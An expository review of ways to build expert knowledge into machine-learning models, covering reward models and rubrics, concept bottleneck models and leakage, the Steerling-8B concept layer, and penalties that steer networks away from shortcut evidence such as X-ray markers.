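Preference judgements take less work. The physician reads two answers and picks the better one. A common method trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* so that

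probability that the physician prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 69%. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. A record of these judgements shows which answer was preferred, but usually not why. A physician may prefer an answer because it tells the patient to call an ambulance. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn the shortcut of favouring length.

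A scoring rubric records the reasons for an expert's judgment as a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about sudden breathlessness, a physician might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about chest pain, and subtract 4 for suggesting leftover antibiotics. An answer that advises emergency care but also suggests the antibiotics would get 1 point out of 8. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test with rubrics that 262 physicians helped write for 5,000 health conversations.

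When developers use a rubric only as a test, they can easily remove a criterion. Without the line on antibiotics, the same answer gets 5 out of 8. If they also use the scores as a training reward, they have to retrain the model to find out how that line affected it. Another language model often does the scoring, and any mistakes it makes in applying the physicians' criteria then affect the training too.

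Expert knowledge supplied as instructions or documents at the time of use is the easiest to remove. A hospital can put its pneumonia guideline in front of each question, then delete it and run the model again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the hospital needs several runs with the guideline and several without it. If the model recommends admission in 18 of 20 runs with the guideline and 11 of 20 without it, the estimated effect is 35 percentage points, with considerable uncertainty. The model won't necessarily follow the guideline. It may also have learned the same advice in training, in which case deleting the document changes little even though the advice affects the model's answers.

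An expert can also correct a language model during a conversation. *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024) tries out rules for such exchanges, in which a language model offers predictions with explanations and a person tests them. The messages are a complete record of what the person contributed, but the correction is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it and supplies it again.

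### Does added knowledge make a model easier to understand?

In *Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment*, Dash, Srinivasan and Baskar (2021) tested whether networks benefit from chemists' definitions. They used 73 datasets on whether compounds stop cancer cells from growing, with an average of about 3,000 compounds in each. Their program applies the definitions to a molecule's atoms and bonds to derive further facts, such as that the molecule contains two fused benzene rings. It then adds each ring to the molecule's description as a separate item connected to the ring's atoms. A graph neural network, which passes information along such connections, learns from the enlarged description.

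Srinivasan and colleagues reported results for this type of network and for a plain layered one. The expert knowledge consisted of about 100 definitions of rings and other chemical groups.

| Network | Better with the definitions | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layered network | 71 datasets | 0 | 2 |
| Graph neural network | 63 datasets | 9 | 1 |

The networks clearly used what the chemists knew, but the counts don't show that a chemist could understand the networks, which still combined the named rings through thousands of learned weights. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore treat intelligibility to the machine and intelligibility to the person separately. They call an expert's knowledge intelligible to a machine if the machine uses it to improve its performance, and a machine's explanation intelligible to a person if the person can refute it. A network can meet the first condition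 without giving any explanation. The benefit of added knowledge also depends on the learner. In an older toxicology experiment they cite, the same added definitions improved one program's accuracy and reduced another's.

Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020) argue in *Semantics of the Black-Box* that knowledge graphs, which store facts as named connections between things, make deep learning models easier to explain. In one of their examples, a student gets a question on projectile motion wrong, and the graph traces the weakness back to quadratic equations, an earlier topic. A teacher could use that explanation, but the graph shows only that one topic depends on the other. Someone would still have to check whether the network's prediction relied on this connection.

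A prediction is easier to explain if it has to follow the named connections in a knowledge graph. Beckh and colleagues describe two recommendation programs that work this way. One learns a weight for each type of path through the graph, and a person can read those weights. The other uses a neural network to rate the paths, so a person can see which path was rated highest but not how the network arrived at the rating.

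Experts can judge an explanation more easily when it uses their own terms. Srinvasan and colleagues report on a COVID-19 system in which networks detect named findings in an X-ray and a decision tree combines them into a diagnosis. A senior radiologist reviewed 30 of its explanations and rejected 13, calling five incomplete and eight incorrect. One rejected explanation left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with COVID-19. The rejections show that the radiologist could engage with the explanations, but a person can also reject an explanation after misreading it. A second radiologist rejected different ones.

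The system had no way to learn from these objections. PEIRS, a program that pathologists used in the early 1990s to interpret laboratory results, could learn from its users' objections. Whenever a pathologist rejected its explanation, they added a rule or an exception. After about four years of routine use, PEIRS had some 2,000 rules, each recording a particular correction. But it couldn't find patterns on its own, so it contained only the knowledge that pathologists had entered.

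### Guarantees and removal compared

| Route | Must the model follow it? | Record of the contribution | How to remove it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen inputs | It can't read an excluded input, but may infer it from others | List of inputs | Change the list and retrain |
| Labels | No | The label, usually without a reason | Delete it and retrain |
| Labelling functions | No | The rule and all its votes | Recompute the labels and retrain |
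| Monotonic constraints and physical laws in the design | Yes, for every input | The constraint | Lift it and retrain |
| Rules as starting weights | No | The original rules | Retrain from a different start |
| Penalties in the loss | No | The formula and λ | Set λ to zero and retrain |
| Rules applied to the output | Yes, for every case they cover | The rule | Delete it |
| Demonstrations and preference judgements | No | The answers or choices, usually without reasons | Delete them and retrain |
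| Rubrics used in training | No | The criteria and points | Delete the criterion and retrain |
| Instructions and documents at the time of use | No | The text | Delete the text and rerun |

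## What happens when experts correct the concepts a model uses?

In a concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part, *g*, reads the input *x* and predicts a list of named concepts, such as fluid in the lung. Another part, *f*, predicts the outcome from those concepts, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). A radiologist who sees that the model has missed some fluid can correct that finding and get a new prediction immediately. When an expert corrects a label instead, predictions usually don't change until someone retrains the network.

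### Correcting one finding

Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and a nurse's note, gives each of two concepts a value between 0 and 1, and computes

log-odds of pneumonia = −1.5 + 2.0 (fluid) + 1.0 (fever)

For one patient, the model assigns fluid a value of 0.2 and fever a value of 1, which gives log-odds of −0.1, or a probability of 48%. The radiologist can see fluid in the image and sets its value to 1, which raises the log-odds to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. Researchers call it an intervention when someone replaces a value inside the model and recomputes the output. This intervention raises the log-odds by 1.6 and the probability by 34 percentage points. The whole increase can be traced to the radiologist's correction because nothing else changed.

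Suppose the nurse then reports that the patient never had a fever. Setting fever to 0 lowers the log-odds by 1.0, and the probability falls to 62%. Each correction changes the log-odds by the same amount in either order, but the radiologist's correction raises the probability by 34 percentage points if it comes first and 37 if it comes second.

This kind of correction applies to one patient, whereas the clinician's edit to the asthma weight changed the prediction for every patient with asthma. If the model misses similar fluid in another scan, the radiologist has to correct it again.

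Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, they fit *f* to the concept labels that people supplied, so it learns from true values of 0 and 1. In sequential training, they train *g* first and fit *f* to its predictions, so *f* can learn to allow for the mistakes *g* makes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce

total loss = outcome loss + λ × concept loss

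where λ sets how much the concept labels matter. The outcome loss then changes *g* as well, pushing the fluid value towards whatever helps to predict pneumonia, even if that has little to do with fluid.

Making every prediction depend on the concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained several basic versions of this kind of model to identify bird species from photographs. The models predicted the concepts correctly about 96% of the time but the species only 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 92% for a network without concepts. On a dataset of other animals, the gap was 2 to 6 percentage points. The most accurate basic version on both datasets used joint training and gave *f* graded concept values, such as 0.2, instead of rounding them.

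### Leakage

Graded values can improve accuracy by carrying information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage, but this also makes corrections less reliable. For example, hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the type of machine helps to predict disease. If the concept list doesn't include machine type, joint training can store it in the fluid value. The model might give patients without fluid a value of 0.1 on an ordinary X-ray and 0.4 on a portable one. Both values round to "no fluid", so a test of concept accuracy doesn't detect the leakage.

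If both patients have a fever, the model predicts probabilities of 43% and 57%. If a radiologist agrees that neither has fluid and sets both fluid values to 0, both probabilities become 38%. The second patient's probability drops from 57% to 38% even though the radiologist only confirmed the model's finding.

Galliamov and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues, who found that joint and sequential training leak more than independent training. Heatmaps in that study also suggested that, under all three methods, the concepts often weren't based on meaningful parts of the image, though heatmaps can mislead. Galliamov and colleagues try to reduce leakage by penalizing the mutual information between images and concept values, which measures how much the values reveal about the image. The penalty raised the accuracy of every model they tried on the birds. Results on the other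 animals were mixed, with some models becoming slightly worse.

Information can also bypass the concepts altogether. Suppose a developer improves the pneumonia model by giving *f* a signal straight from the image:

log-odds of pneumonia = −1.5 + 0.5 (fluid) + 1.0 (fever) + 1.5 (direct signal)

If the direct signal also reflects fluid and equals 0.2, the first patient's probability is still 48%. But when the radiologist sets fluid to 1, the probability rises only to 57%, because most of the model's information about fluid comes through the direct signal, which the correction doesn't change. The radiologist sees the same two concepts on the screen as in the original model.

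Even without a direct signal, a long list of concepts can let information through. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model can be accurate even if its concept values are random combinations of the network's features. For example, suppose a network has two features, *a* and *b*, and outputs 3a + b. A developer could define "fluid" as a + b and "fever" as a − b. These definitions are meaningless, but 2 × fluid + fever still equals the output exactly. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

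In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the parts of a bird in a photograph that several concepts describe. The model's scores for several of those concepts rose, and two of the four concepts displayed in the paper became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly. Huang and colleagues see this as consistent with leakage. They also compared how neatly three models organised the internal features behind each concept. On the bird dataset, the models' concept accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, while their organisation scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.62. These scores come from single training runs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that well-organised features may still respond to the wrong part of the image.

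### Simulated experts

With real images, researchers rarely know the true rule connecting the concepts to the outcome, so they can't easily tell why a correction failed. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoided this problem by setting the rule themselves. They borrowed two fictional types of robot, Glorps and Drents, from earlier research on how explanations help people learn, and made a robot's type depend on physical features such as foot shape. They let different correctors change the concepts a bottleneck model was least sure of. One corrector was always right, one was a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, and one was a language model that looked at the picture.

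| Concepts corrected per robot | Accuracy with a perfect corrector | With a simulated expert | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All uncertain ones | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

A network without concepts reached 88%, so the bottleneck model needed corrections to compete with it. The simulated expert's first correction helped, but allowing more lowered accuracy, probably because the expert began to overrule predictions that were already good. If the model predicts one concept correctly half the time and another 95% of the time, an expert who is right 80% of the time should correct only the first.

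The language model also answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but its mistakes clustered on whether the robot had knees. The bottleneck model could only guess about knees too, so this was the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, the gains from their corrections swapped as well. A hospital choosing people or programs to review a model's findings would therefore need to know how accurate they are on the findings the model gets wrong, because their average accuracy could be misleading.

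Experts can also constrain a model's weights, which can make corrections less useful. The researchers imagined a practitioner who, wrongly but plausibly, forbids a negative weight on knees. Training then set the weight to zero, so the knees value no longer affected the output. This made the model more accurate before any corrections, because its predictions of that concept were unreliable. But it also reduced the gain from correcting every concept from about eight percentage points to one or two.

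An expert also cannot correct a concept that is missing from the list. In another test, the list named the six foot shapes in the training pictures, but 40% of the test robots had other shapes. The model correctly marked all six shapes as absent for these robots, so there was nothing to correct. Even with every listed concept correct, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

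Concepts can also save experts time by letting them check only part of a case. Skirzyński and colleagues asked models to decide whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, which depends on 27 conditions, one for each row, column and block. Models could pass boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the ones they decided. With hard-to-read images, the bottleneck model decided 59% of the boards, compared with 4% for a network without concepts. When people checked up to three conditions on each board it had passed to them, it could decide 71%. This took about 4% of the work of checking every condition on every board.

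However, small errors add up over a long list of conditions. If a model misreads each of the 27 conditions 1% of the time, independently, it will make at least one mistake on 24% of the boards. At an error rate of 3%, it will do so on 56%.

### What leakage buys

Removing all leakage isn't obviously the right goal, because an incomplete list of concepts leaves out information that the prediction needs. Concept embedding models deliberately let some of that information through by representing each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single value. In the test with missing foot shapes, a model of this type was 85.8% accurate before any corrections, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary bottleneck model. After a perfect corrector had dealt with all the uncertain concepts, their accuracies were 87.6% and 85.7%. Leakage raised accuracy by about eight points without corrections, but it also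 reduced how much corrections helped.

In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) concede that concept embedding models gain accuracy at the expense of transparency. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the co-authors, helped develop these models. Whether the tradeoff is good depends on what information leaks. A foot shape missing from the concept list is legitimate evidence about a robot's type, whereas the style of an X-ray marker is a shortcut. Because the leaked information has no name, a clinician can't tell from a model's concepts which kind it is using.

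De Santis and colleagues propose a more controlled way to make up for missing concepts. Their model has several formulas that use only the concepts, and a selector that reads the input and chooses one of them. The selector's choice still lets some information bypass the concepts. But if there are four formulas and the selector picks exactly one, it can sort patients into only four groups, and a clinician can read all four formulas.

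### Where the concepts come from

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, because a task with 14 concepts needs 14 labels for every image. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers since 2020 that train concept bottleneck models on existing datasets, and 72 of them used the same collection of 11,788 bird photographs. Seven used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. Its labels contain errors and gaps, and some of the findings are a matter of judgement.

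Many developers therefore let other models choose and label the concepts. Shi and colleagues ask a language model to list the concepts that go with each class, such as the visible features of a bird species. An object detector then searches each training image for the concepts on its class's list and marks those it detects with enough confidence as present. This needs no expert, but it can make the labels depend on the class as well as the image. If the language model leaves a white wing bar off the list for one species, the detector never searches for it in those photographs, and the labels record it as absent even when it is visible. A network trained on these labels can then learn that "wing bar" means belonging to a species with wing bars on its list. Shi and colleagues don't test for this problem, but it follows from how they create the labels.

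Correcting a model's concepts can make it much less accurate if the concept labels it was trained on were wrong, as happened with the robots. When the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to label the training concepts, the bottleneck model was 71.9% accurate. Correcting a single concept to its true value lowered accuracy to 60.8%, and correcting all the uncertain ones lowered it to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

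To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's graded concept values to 0 or 1. Rounding 0.4 to 0 doesn't change the model's answer about a concept, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on information leaked through the exact values, as the pneumonia model did for portable X-rays, and any correction erased that information. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets. Developers can run this test without new labels before giving a model to experts.

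### JOEL

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a correction has no effect on later cases. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes JOEL, a system from the fraud-detection company Feedzai that uses corrections for further training. Its network predicts concepts such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history", then uses them to decide whether a payment is fraudulent. A fraud analyst reviews the payment and marks the concepts that justify their own decision. After a certain number of reviews, the program adjusts the network's weights to fit the analysts' answers.

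The first concept labels came from the company's existing fraud rules. The researchers made about 300 links between rules and concepts, and specialists checked the work. For example, a rule that detects a customer trying several cards in a week counts as a sign of both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". These links let the researchers label 9.3 million payments without asking analysts to review each one.

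The network predicted the rules' labels well, with an average AUC of 0.84 across 12 concepts. On payments that three analysts had labelled, the average was only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. For "suspicious customer", the AUC was 0.94 against the rules' labels and 0.46 against the analysts'. The two sets of payments may have differed in difficulty, but the network seems to have learned when the rules apply, which isn't quite what the analysts meant by the concept.

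Balayan and colleagues then trained the network further on 1,000 of the analysts' reviews and tested it on 561 others. The average AUC rose to 0.61. "Suspicious items" improved most, from 0.29 to 0.71, but four of the 12 concepts got worse, including "good customer history", which fell from 0.43 to 0.33. The researchers suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently, and suggest using only feedback on which several analysts agree. In a small test, the analysts made the right decision only about 60% to 64% of the time.

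Balayan and colleagues report how the feedback affected the concepts, but not whether it improved the network's fraud decisions or helped the analysts make better ones. As with ordinary labels, tracing one analyst's feedback to a later decision would require training the network again without that feedback.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

The examples so far have at most a few hundred concepts, but a language model writes about almost everything. Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, has a layer with about 33,000 named concepts. Guide Labs, which developed the model, says in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that any word the model generates can be traced to the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to the model's training data.

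Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, explain how the layer works. At each position in a text, the network produces a list of numbers, *h*, from which an ordinary language model would directly compute a score for every possible word. Steerling-8B first splits the list into three parts:

h = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

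Each named concept has a direction that stays the same throughout the text and an activation between 0 and 1 that varies by position. Its contribution to *h* is its activation times its direction. The model also learns roughly 100,000 discovered concepts, which nobody has named. The remainder is the part of *h* that neither kind of concept accounts for. Because the word scores depend linearly on *h*, each score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the remainder.

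Suppose the word "pneumonia" has a score of 4.0, of which 1.5 comes from named concepts, 2.0 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder. The concept "respiratory disease" has an activation of 0.6 and contributes 1.2 to the score. If an expert halves the activation to 0.3 and keeps everything else fixed, the contribution also halves, and the score falls by 0.6 to 3.4. The expert can calculate this effect directly, without estimating it.

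The sum would still be exact if the concepts were nonsense, because the remainder makes up any difference. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a model could rely mostly on the remainder, so they train Steerling-8B to keep it small. Guide Labs reports that concepts supply over 84% of the contributions to word scores, and that removing the remainder makes little difference on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts. In the constructed example, concepts supply 87.5% of the score, but named concepts supply only 37.5%.

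### Naming and steering 33,000 concepts

No group of experts could label enough text to train this layer, so the developers used a language model to tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained another program to label about 11 billion passages. Each label applies to a whole passage, so during training a concept only has to appear somewhere in the passage. If three words have activations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 for a concept, the model's probability that the passage contains it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80%.

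The company also tested whether the concepts made sense to people by showing nine annotators lists of words typical of the passages labelled with each of 100 concepts. They recognised a concept in 55% of their ratings and judged the words incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. Machine-written names averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. This is reasonable evidence that most of the names suit the labelled passages, but the annotators didn't judge what the trained model's activations respond to.

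Users can change the model's output by strengthening or weakening a concept, without retraining. The program adds the concept's direction to the network's internal values in several layers before the concept layer. The network can transform this addition, so its effect on the output may not match the simple subtraction in the "pneumonia" example. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing made publishing words less likely, but it also promoted unrelated words, such as "breakpoints", that happened to point the opposite way. To weaken a concept, the developers therefore lower only the scores of words that fit it.

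According to the technical report, Guide Labs' method finds training passages similar to an output but doesn't measure their influence on it. The release post overstates this by describing the passages as the data that drove the output. The method may return passages that had no effect and miss influential ones that look quite different from the output. Measuring influence means estimating what the model would have written without a given passage, as influence functions try to do.

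### The cost, and what the concepts cause

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models that took roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. This comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, since the models also differ in their training data and design. The company's tests of smaller models with and without the layer are better suited to measuring that effect. The developers conclude from these tests that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in the exponents that describe how performance improves with computation, and that its effect on performance doesn't grow. But if the exponents differ by a fixed amount, the gap between models with and without the layer can grow slowly as computation increases. If the exponents for the loss differed by 0.01, a thousandfold increase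 in computation would change the ratio between the two models' losses by about 7%.

A more basic objection is that training a model to display readable concepts may not make those concepts the causes of its output. The network could produce a word for other reasons and show plausible concept activations alongside it. Steerling-8B's design partly answers this objection, because a concept's activation is used to calculate the word's score, and changing the activation changes the score. But the activation may respond to more than the concept's name implies. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would be correct, but a reader would still misunderstand why the model produced the word.

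To limit such leakage, the developers sometimes replace the predicted concepts with the labels during training, as independent training always does for *f*. They do this less often as training goes on, so the model increasingly learns from its own graded values, which can leak.

All of these results come from the company, but it has released the model's weights, so other researchers could run the rounding test on Steerling-8B or remove the discovered concepts along with the remainder. If the model wrote much worse with only its named concepts, most of the 84% would come from concepts that no expert can read or correct.

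## How can experts correct a network that relies on the wrong evidence?

Most deep networks have no concept layer, so an expert who objects to a prediction has no named value to correct. The expert can still identify the wrong evidence precisely. A radiologist may see from a heatmap that a network relies on the side marker on an X-ray, or a biologist may see that it relies on the dish instead of the leaf. Developers can then penalise the use of that evidence during training, find and remove its representation inside the trained network, or rewrite the weights that store a particular fact.

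Any of these corrections can change predictions that nobody meant to change. In the constructed asthma regression, the formula showed exactly which patients an edit affected. In a deep network, a developer has to test whether the target behaviour changed, whether related cases changed as they should, and whether unrelated cases stayed the same.

| Correction | Target behaviour | Related cases that should change | Unrelated cases that should not |
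|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore side markers on X-rays | Swapping the marker no longer changes the diagnosis | Markers in a style absent from training | Patients whose diagnosis rests on visible fluid |
| Ignore gender when predicting a profession | Changing "she" to "he" no longer changes the answer | First names and other indirect signs of gender | Biographies that describe the person's work |
| Replace the first-choice antibiotic for pneumonia | The model names the new drug | Rephrased questions, and warnings that apply to the new drug | The first choice for an ear infection |

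### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add an expert's objection to the loss. The expert marks the inputs that should not matter in a given case, and training penalises the network if its output is sensitive to them:

loss = prediction loss + λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σ_k log pₙk)²

Here pₙk is the probability that the network assigns to class k for case n, and xₙd is input d of that case. Aₙd is 1 if the expert marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights.

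In a constructed example of what the penalty adds, every patient with pneumonia in the training X-rays has both fluid and a certain side marker, and every other patient has neither. Three models then make identical predictions on the training data.

| Log-odds of pneumonia | Prediction loss per image | Penalty per image, before multiplying by λ | Prediction for a healthy patient with the marker |
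|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × marker − 2 | 0.13 | 9.3 | 88% |
| 2 × fluid + 2 × marker − 2 | 0.13 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 4 × fluid − 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 12% |

Training on the labels alone does not favor any one model. Once a radiologist marks the side marker as irrelevant, the third model has the lowest total loss.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares. They also mixed flower measurements into a table of breast cancer data. Removing the flower measurements from the test cases lowered an ordinary network's accuracy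 from 92% to 81% but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

An expert may not have to mark every case. In one task that either of two rules could solve equally well, ordinary training always found the same rule. Marking the pixels that rule relied on in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made the network switch to the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training step included some of them.

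Developers usually choose λ by accuracy on held-out cases, which is misleading if those cases contain the same shortcut, because a network can score well by keeping it. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size. If λ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing.

Because the penalty uses gradients, a network could in principle become insensitive to slight changes in a marker but still change its diagnosis when someone swaps the whole marker. A developer can check for this by swapping markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

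If no expert has marked anything, the same formula can produce alternative networks. The program trains a network, marks whatever that network relied on most, and trains another to avoid it. On the digits, the second network no longer depended on the squares, though some later networks used them again. An expert would still have to recognise which network relied on better evidence.

### Correcting explanations case by case

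Marking thousands of images in advance is tedious, and an expert may not know what to mark until the network has gone wrong. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes CAIPI, a program that asks for corrections during training. It picks a case, often one the model is unsure about, and shows the user the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. If both are right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts the model should not have relied on.

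CAIPI turns those marks into new training examples. For an X-ray with a side marker, it would make copies with the marker randomised or replaced and keep the same diagnosis. The model then trains on the copies along with the original. This works with any kind of model, including those without gradients.

On photographs of clothing with squares planted in the corners, an ordinary network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, about the same as the gradient penalty. In this test, a program simulated the user and always marked every irrelevant part correctly.

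The learner must also be able to use the correction. In a task where two rules always agreed in the training data, corrections barely affected a standard linear classifier, which could fit both rules at once, but they did steer a version designed to rely on few inputs.

People can notice when a model uses the wrong reasons if they know the right rule. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated program learning to classify tiny images. Its predictions were the same in every session, but the explanations differed. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the program had learned the right rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations settled on the right rule and fell to 12% when they never did. The students had been told the rule, whereas a radiologist looking at a heatmap may have to work out what the network is using.

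In theory, a learner can make far fewer mistakes when an expert gives reasons as well as labels. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that justifies each prediction with an earlier example. If it calls a horse a zebra because it resembles an earlier zebra, the teacher gives the right label and a feature that distinguishes the two animals, such as the lack of stripes. In one problem the paper constructs, a learner that receives only labels can be made to err without limit, while one that also receives such features needs to make at most one mistake. This guarantee requires a teacher who never errs. The paper also proves that if the teacher sometimes errs, no general method can ensure that the learner's extra mistakes become negligible over time.

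### Leaves and the gel beneath them

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test on real scientific data. The researchers photographed small discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel. One camera took ordinary colour images and another recorded many more wavelengths of light. A network trained on the images from the second camera distinguished healthy from infected leaves with 99% accuracy. The researchers found this suspicious because the task is hard and only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

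GradCAM heatmaps showed that the network used the gel under the leaf to identify infected samples, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but a plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers therefore penalised the network for using anything outside the leaf. They applied the penalty to gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. The corrected network's heatmaps highlighted the leaf, often the spots.

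The network's accuracy fell to 95%, as expected when it could no longer use a clue that worked in that laboratory. Every image contained gel, so the researchers had no test images without it. They instead replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average colour.

| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
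| Background replaced with the average of the gel areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the original network did no better than chance. The corrected network did much better, but it still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. Either it had not entirely stopped using the gel, or the artificial backgrounds affected its predictions in some other way.

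The correction worked less well on the ordinary colour images, where no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely. Schramowski and colleagues suggest that the useful signs of disease lie mostly at wavelengths the colour camera doesn't record, so the network would have little else to use. They also applied a penalty to the horse photographs with the copyright mark. The heatmaps stopped highlighting the mark, and accuracy on the five kinds of object tested fell from 78% to 73%.

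The leaf study simulated the interaction between the expert and the network, though it is often cited as an example of the two working together. The physiologist made one decision about the background, and the researchers applied it to all the images.

### Does a better heatmap mean a better network?

Schramowski and colleagues judged their correction partly by its heatmaps. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether heatmaps reliably show that a correction has worked. They built two sets of chest X-rays with a known shortcut. In one, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital dataset, and in the test data 90% came from another. In the other set, pneumonia was linked in the same way to the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the patient. A network that learned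 the shortcut would do badly on the test data.

The researchers compared several ways of training a network to use the relevant part of an image. GradMask is a gradient penalty similar to that of Ross and colleagues. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal values for an X-ray and for a copy with a scrambled background. The simplest method trains the network only on the scrambled copies. The table gives averages over ten training runs. "Overlap" measures how closely the most highlighted part of an integrated gradients heatmap matches the region the researchers or radiologists had marked as relevant, where 1 is a perfect match.

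| Training method | AUC, hospitals reversed | Overlap | AUC, beam direction reversed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Scrambled backgrounds only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

The penalty that had worked well on digits made the network worse in the first test and barely changed it in the second. ActDiff gave the largest improvement on the second test, from 0.20 to 0.68, even though its heatmaps moved further from the marked region. GradMask tied for the best overlap with that region on the same test but did no better than chance. A radiologist who approved a correction because the heatmap had moved to the lungs could easily have approved the wrong network.

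The methods could also damage a sound network. When Viviano and colleagues removed the shortcut from the training data, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 in the first task and from 0.76 to 0.60 in the second. The penalty of Ross and colleagues did almost no harm in this case.

One likely reason for the poor match is that a shortcut can lie inside the region the expert marks as relevant. If one hospital's images are slightly sharper, the lungs in them are sharper too, so no mark drawn on the image can separate sharpness from disease. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used fairly small medical datasets with extreme shifts. On artificial images where the shortcut was clearly separate from the relevant region, better heatmaps did accompany better accuracy.

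### Penalties without an expert's mark

Some methods penalise every feature that an expert has not approved, in the hope that the shortcut is among them. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies this approach in models that combine named concepts with unnamed features from another network. Some of the unnamed features are legitimate and some are shortcuts, and the developer can't tell which. The penalties act on the weights on these features, so the results don't directly apply to gradient penalties.

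Such a penalty can backfire. Suppose the correct outcome is u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are legitimate but unnamed, and a shortcut s always equals their sum in the training data. The correct weights for (u₁, u₂, s) are (1, 1, 0), but (0, 0, 1) fits the data equally well. One common penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, is 2 for the correct model and 1 for the shortcut, so training produces the shortcut model. If the penalty is instead the sum of the squared weights, the model that fits with the smallest penalty is (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which still relies mostly on s.

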